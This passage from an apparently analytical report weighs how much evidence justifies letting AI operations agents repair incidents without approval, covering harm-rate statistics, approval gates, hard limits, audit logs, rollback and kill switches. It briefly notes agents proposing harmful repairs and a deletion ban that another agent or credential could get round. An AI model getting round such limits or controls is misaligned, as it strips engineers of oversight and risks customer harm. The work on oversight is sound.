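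A team whose agent handles ten incidents a month would need two and a half years to collect 300. By then it would probably have changed the model several times, so the early incidents would be evidence about a different agent. A large network can collect 300 incidents in hours, but they may not be independent. If one faulty release causes 200 of them and the agent applies the same repair each time, those 200 are closer to one piece of evidence than to 200.

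A single total can also hide the risky cases. Suppose 270 of the 300 repairs were traffic shifts and 30 were database changes. Those 30 changes are too few to rule out a harm rate of 9.5%. The team could reasonably let the agent shift traffic by itself and keep requiring approval for database changes.

Engineers also have to notice the harm. If the shop's monitoring detects only half of all harmful actions, their true rate could still be about 2% after 300 incidents with no detected harm. Duplicate charges, for example, are easy to miss.

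An approval gate complicates the count further. If engineers rejected six harmful proposals during the 300 incidents, no customers were harmed, but the agent's error rate was still 2%. Before removing the gate, the team should count harmful proposals as well as harmful outcomes, so the audit record should include rejected actions.

Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. A frequent action provides enough evidence sooner, and a reversible one makes mistakes along the way less harmful. Teams can also replay old incidents or have the agent propose repairs for live ones without carrying them out. Both methods add cases quickly but can't show how a repair would have affected other systems.

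The calculation doesn't account for how severe the harm is. A 0.1% chance of briefly slowing one server may be acceptable, but the same chance of deleting every order is not. For the most harmful actions, a team may never collect enough clean incidents, which is a strong argument for AWS's ban on deletions.

### Can hard limits replace explanation?

For narrow actions that are easy to reverse, hard limits can largely replace an advance explanation. When AI Operator handles a minor incident alone, Actus runs the repair without requiring an engineer to read the agent's reasons first. The restricted list of tools, the dry run and the capacity check provide the protection, and none of them depends on the agent's explanation.

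Limits are much weaker when an action's danger depends on circumstances. Forbidding deletion is simple, but a restart that is harmless at 3 a.m. can cause an overload at noon. Somebody has to think of the right check in advance, and even that check can miss a hidden fault, as in Microsoft's November outage.

Strict limits also block good repairs. In Takayama's test, AWS's software stopped the agent from restoring access to a database. An engineer who has to finish such a repair by hand needs to know what the agent found and why it chose that change. The same is true whenever Actus refers a risky action to an engineer. Engineers will therefore need explanations more often as limits become stricter.

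Explanations also help a team decide where to set limits. If an agent requests a blocked action 50 times, engineers need its evidence to judge whether to allow the action or fix the agent. Google uses both limits and explanations. Its agents must log the signals they used, the causes they considered, their reasons and their confidence, even though Actus doesn't depend on those logs being accurate.

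The precondition claim is therefore too broad if it requires an engineer to read an explanation before every action. It would be more useful to require that the agent supply evidence an engineer can check whenever a person must decide, and that the system keep the evidence for the other actions. The rival claim still depends on someone setting the limits correctly, which was the difficulty in the Cost Explorer outage.

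### Practitioners' demands and the available tools

Most of the demands now have at least a product or a working prototype, but none has E4 evidence. The grades below are approximate because they extend Zhao and colleagues' scale to tools outside the original audit.

| Demand | Available tools | Strength of evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the work right and check it | Google's nightly tests; outcome checks by Actus and AWS Ops Agent | E3, with no published harm rate for either | Harm rates for each type of action, including effects on other systems |
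| Cite evidence for every claim | Log-Insight; Google's alert reports, which link to source data | E2 to E3 | A test of whether engineers reject more harmful actions |
| Show the exact change first | Actus's dry run; AWS Ops Agent's proposals | E3 | Published accuracy of the predicted effects |
| Give a short summary | AWS Ops Agent's live summary of impact, likely cause and next steps | E3 | A study of engineers using it under pressure |
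| Keep a lasting log | CloudTrail and AWS's agent journal; Google's stored traces | E3 | Later effects, such as duplicate charges, linked to the action |
| Record each step and the permissions in force | Shah and Kathrotia's record; OpenTelemetry's unfinished conventions | E1 | A stable shared format that works across companies |
| Map what depends on what | AWS Ops Agent's automatic map of applications and resources | E3 | A measure of how many dependencies the map misses |
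| Make changes cleanly reversible | STRATUS, YoloFS and AgentRewind; AWS's rollback steps | E1 for the research systems; at most E3 for AWS | Success rates in production, and a remedy for external effects |
| Keep irreversible actions out of automation | AWS Ops Agent's ban on deletions | E3 | Protection when another agent or credential offers a way round |
| Leave production rollbacks to a person | Approval in AWS Ops Agent; an optional setting in Azure SRE Agent | E3 | Evidence on how well engineers judge these requests |
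| Provide a kill switch | Google's Red Button; AWS's option to stop a plan | E3 | Published tests of how quickly it stops the harm |
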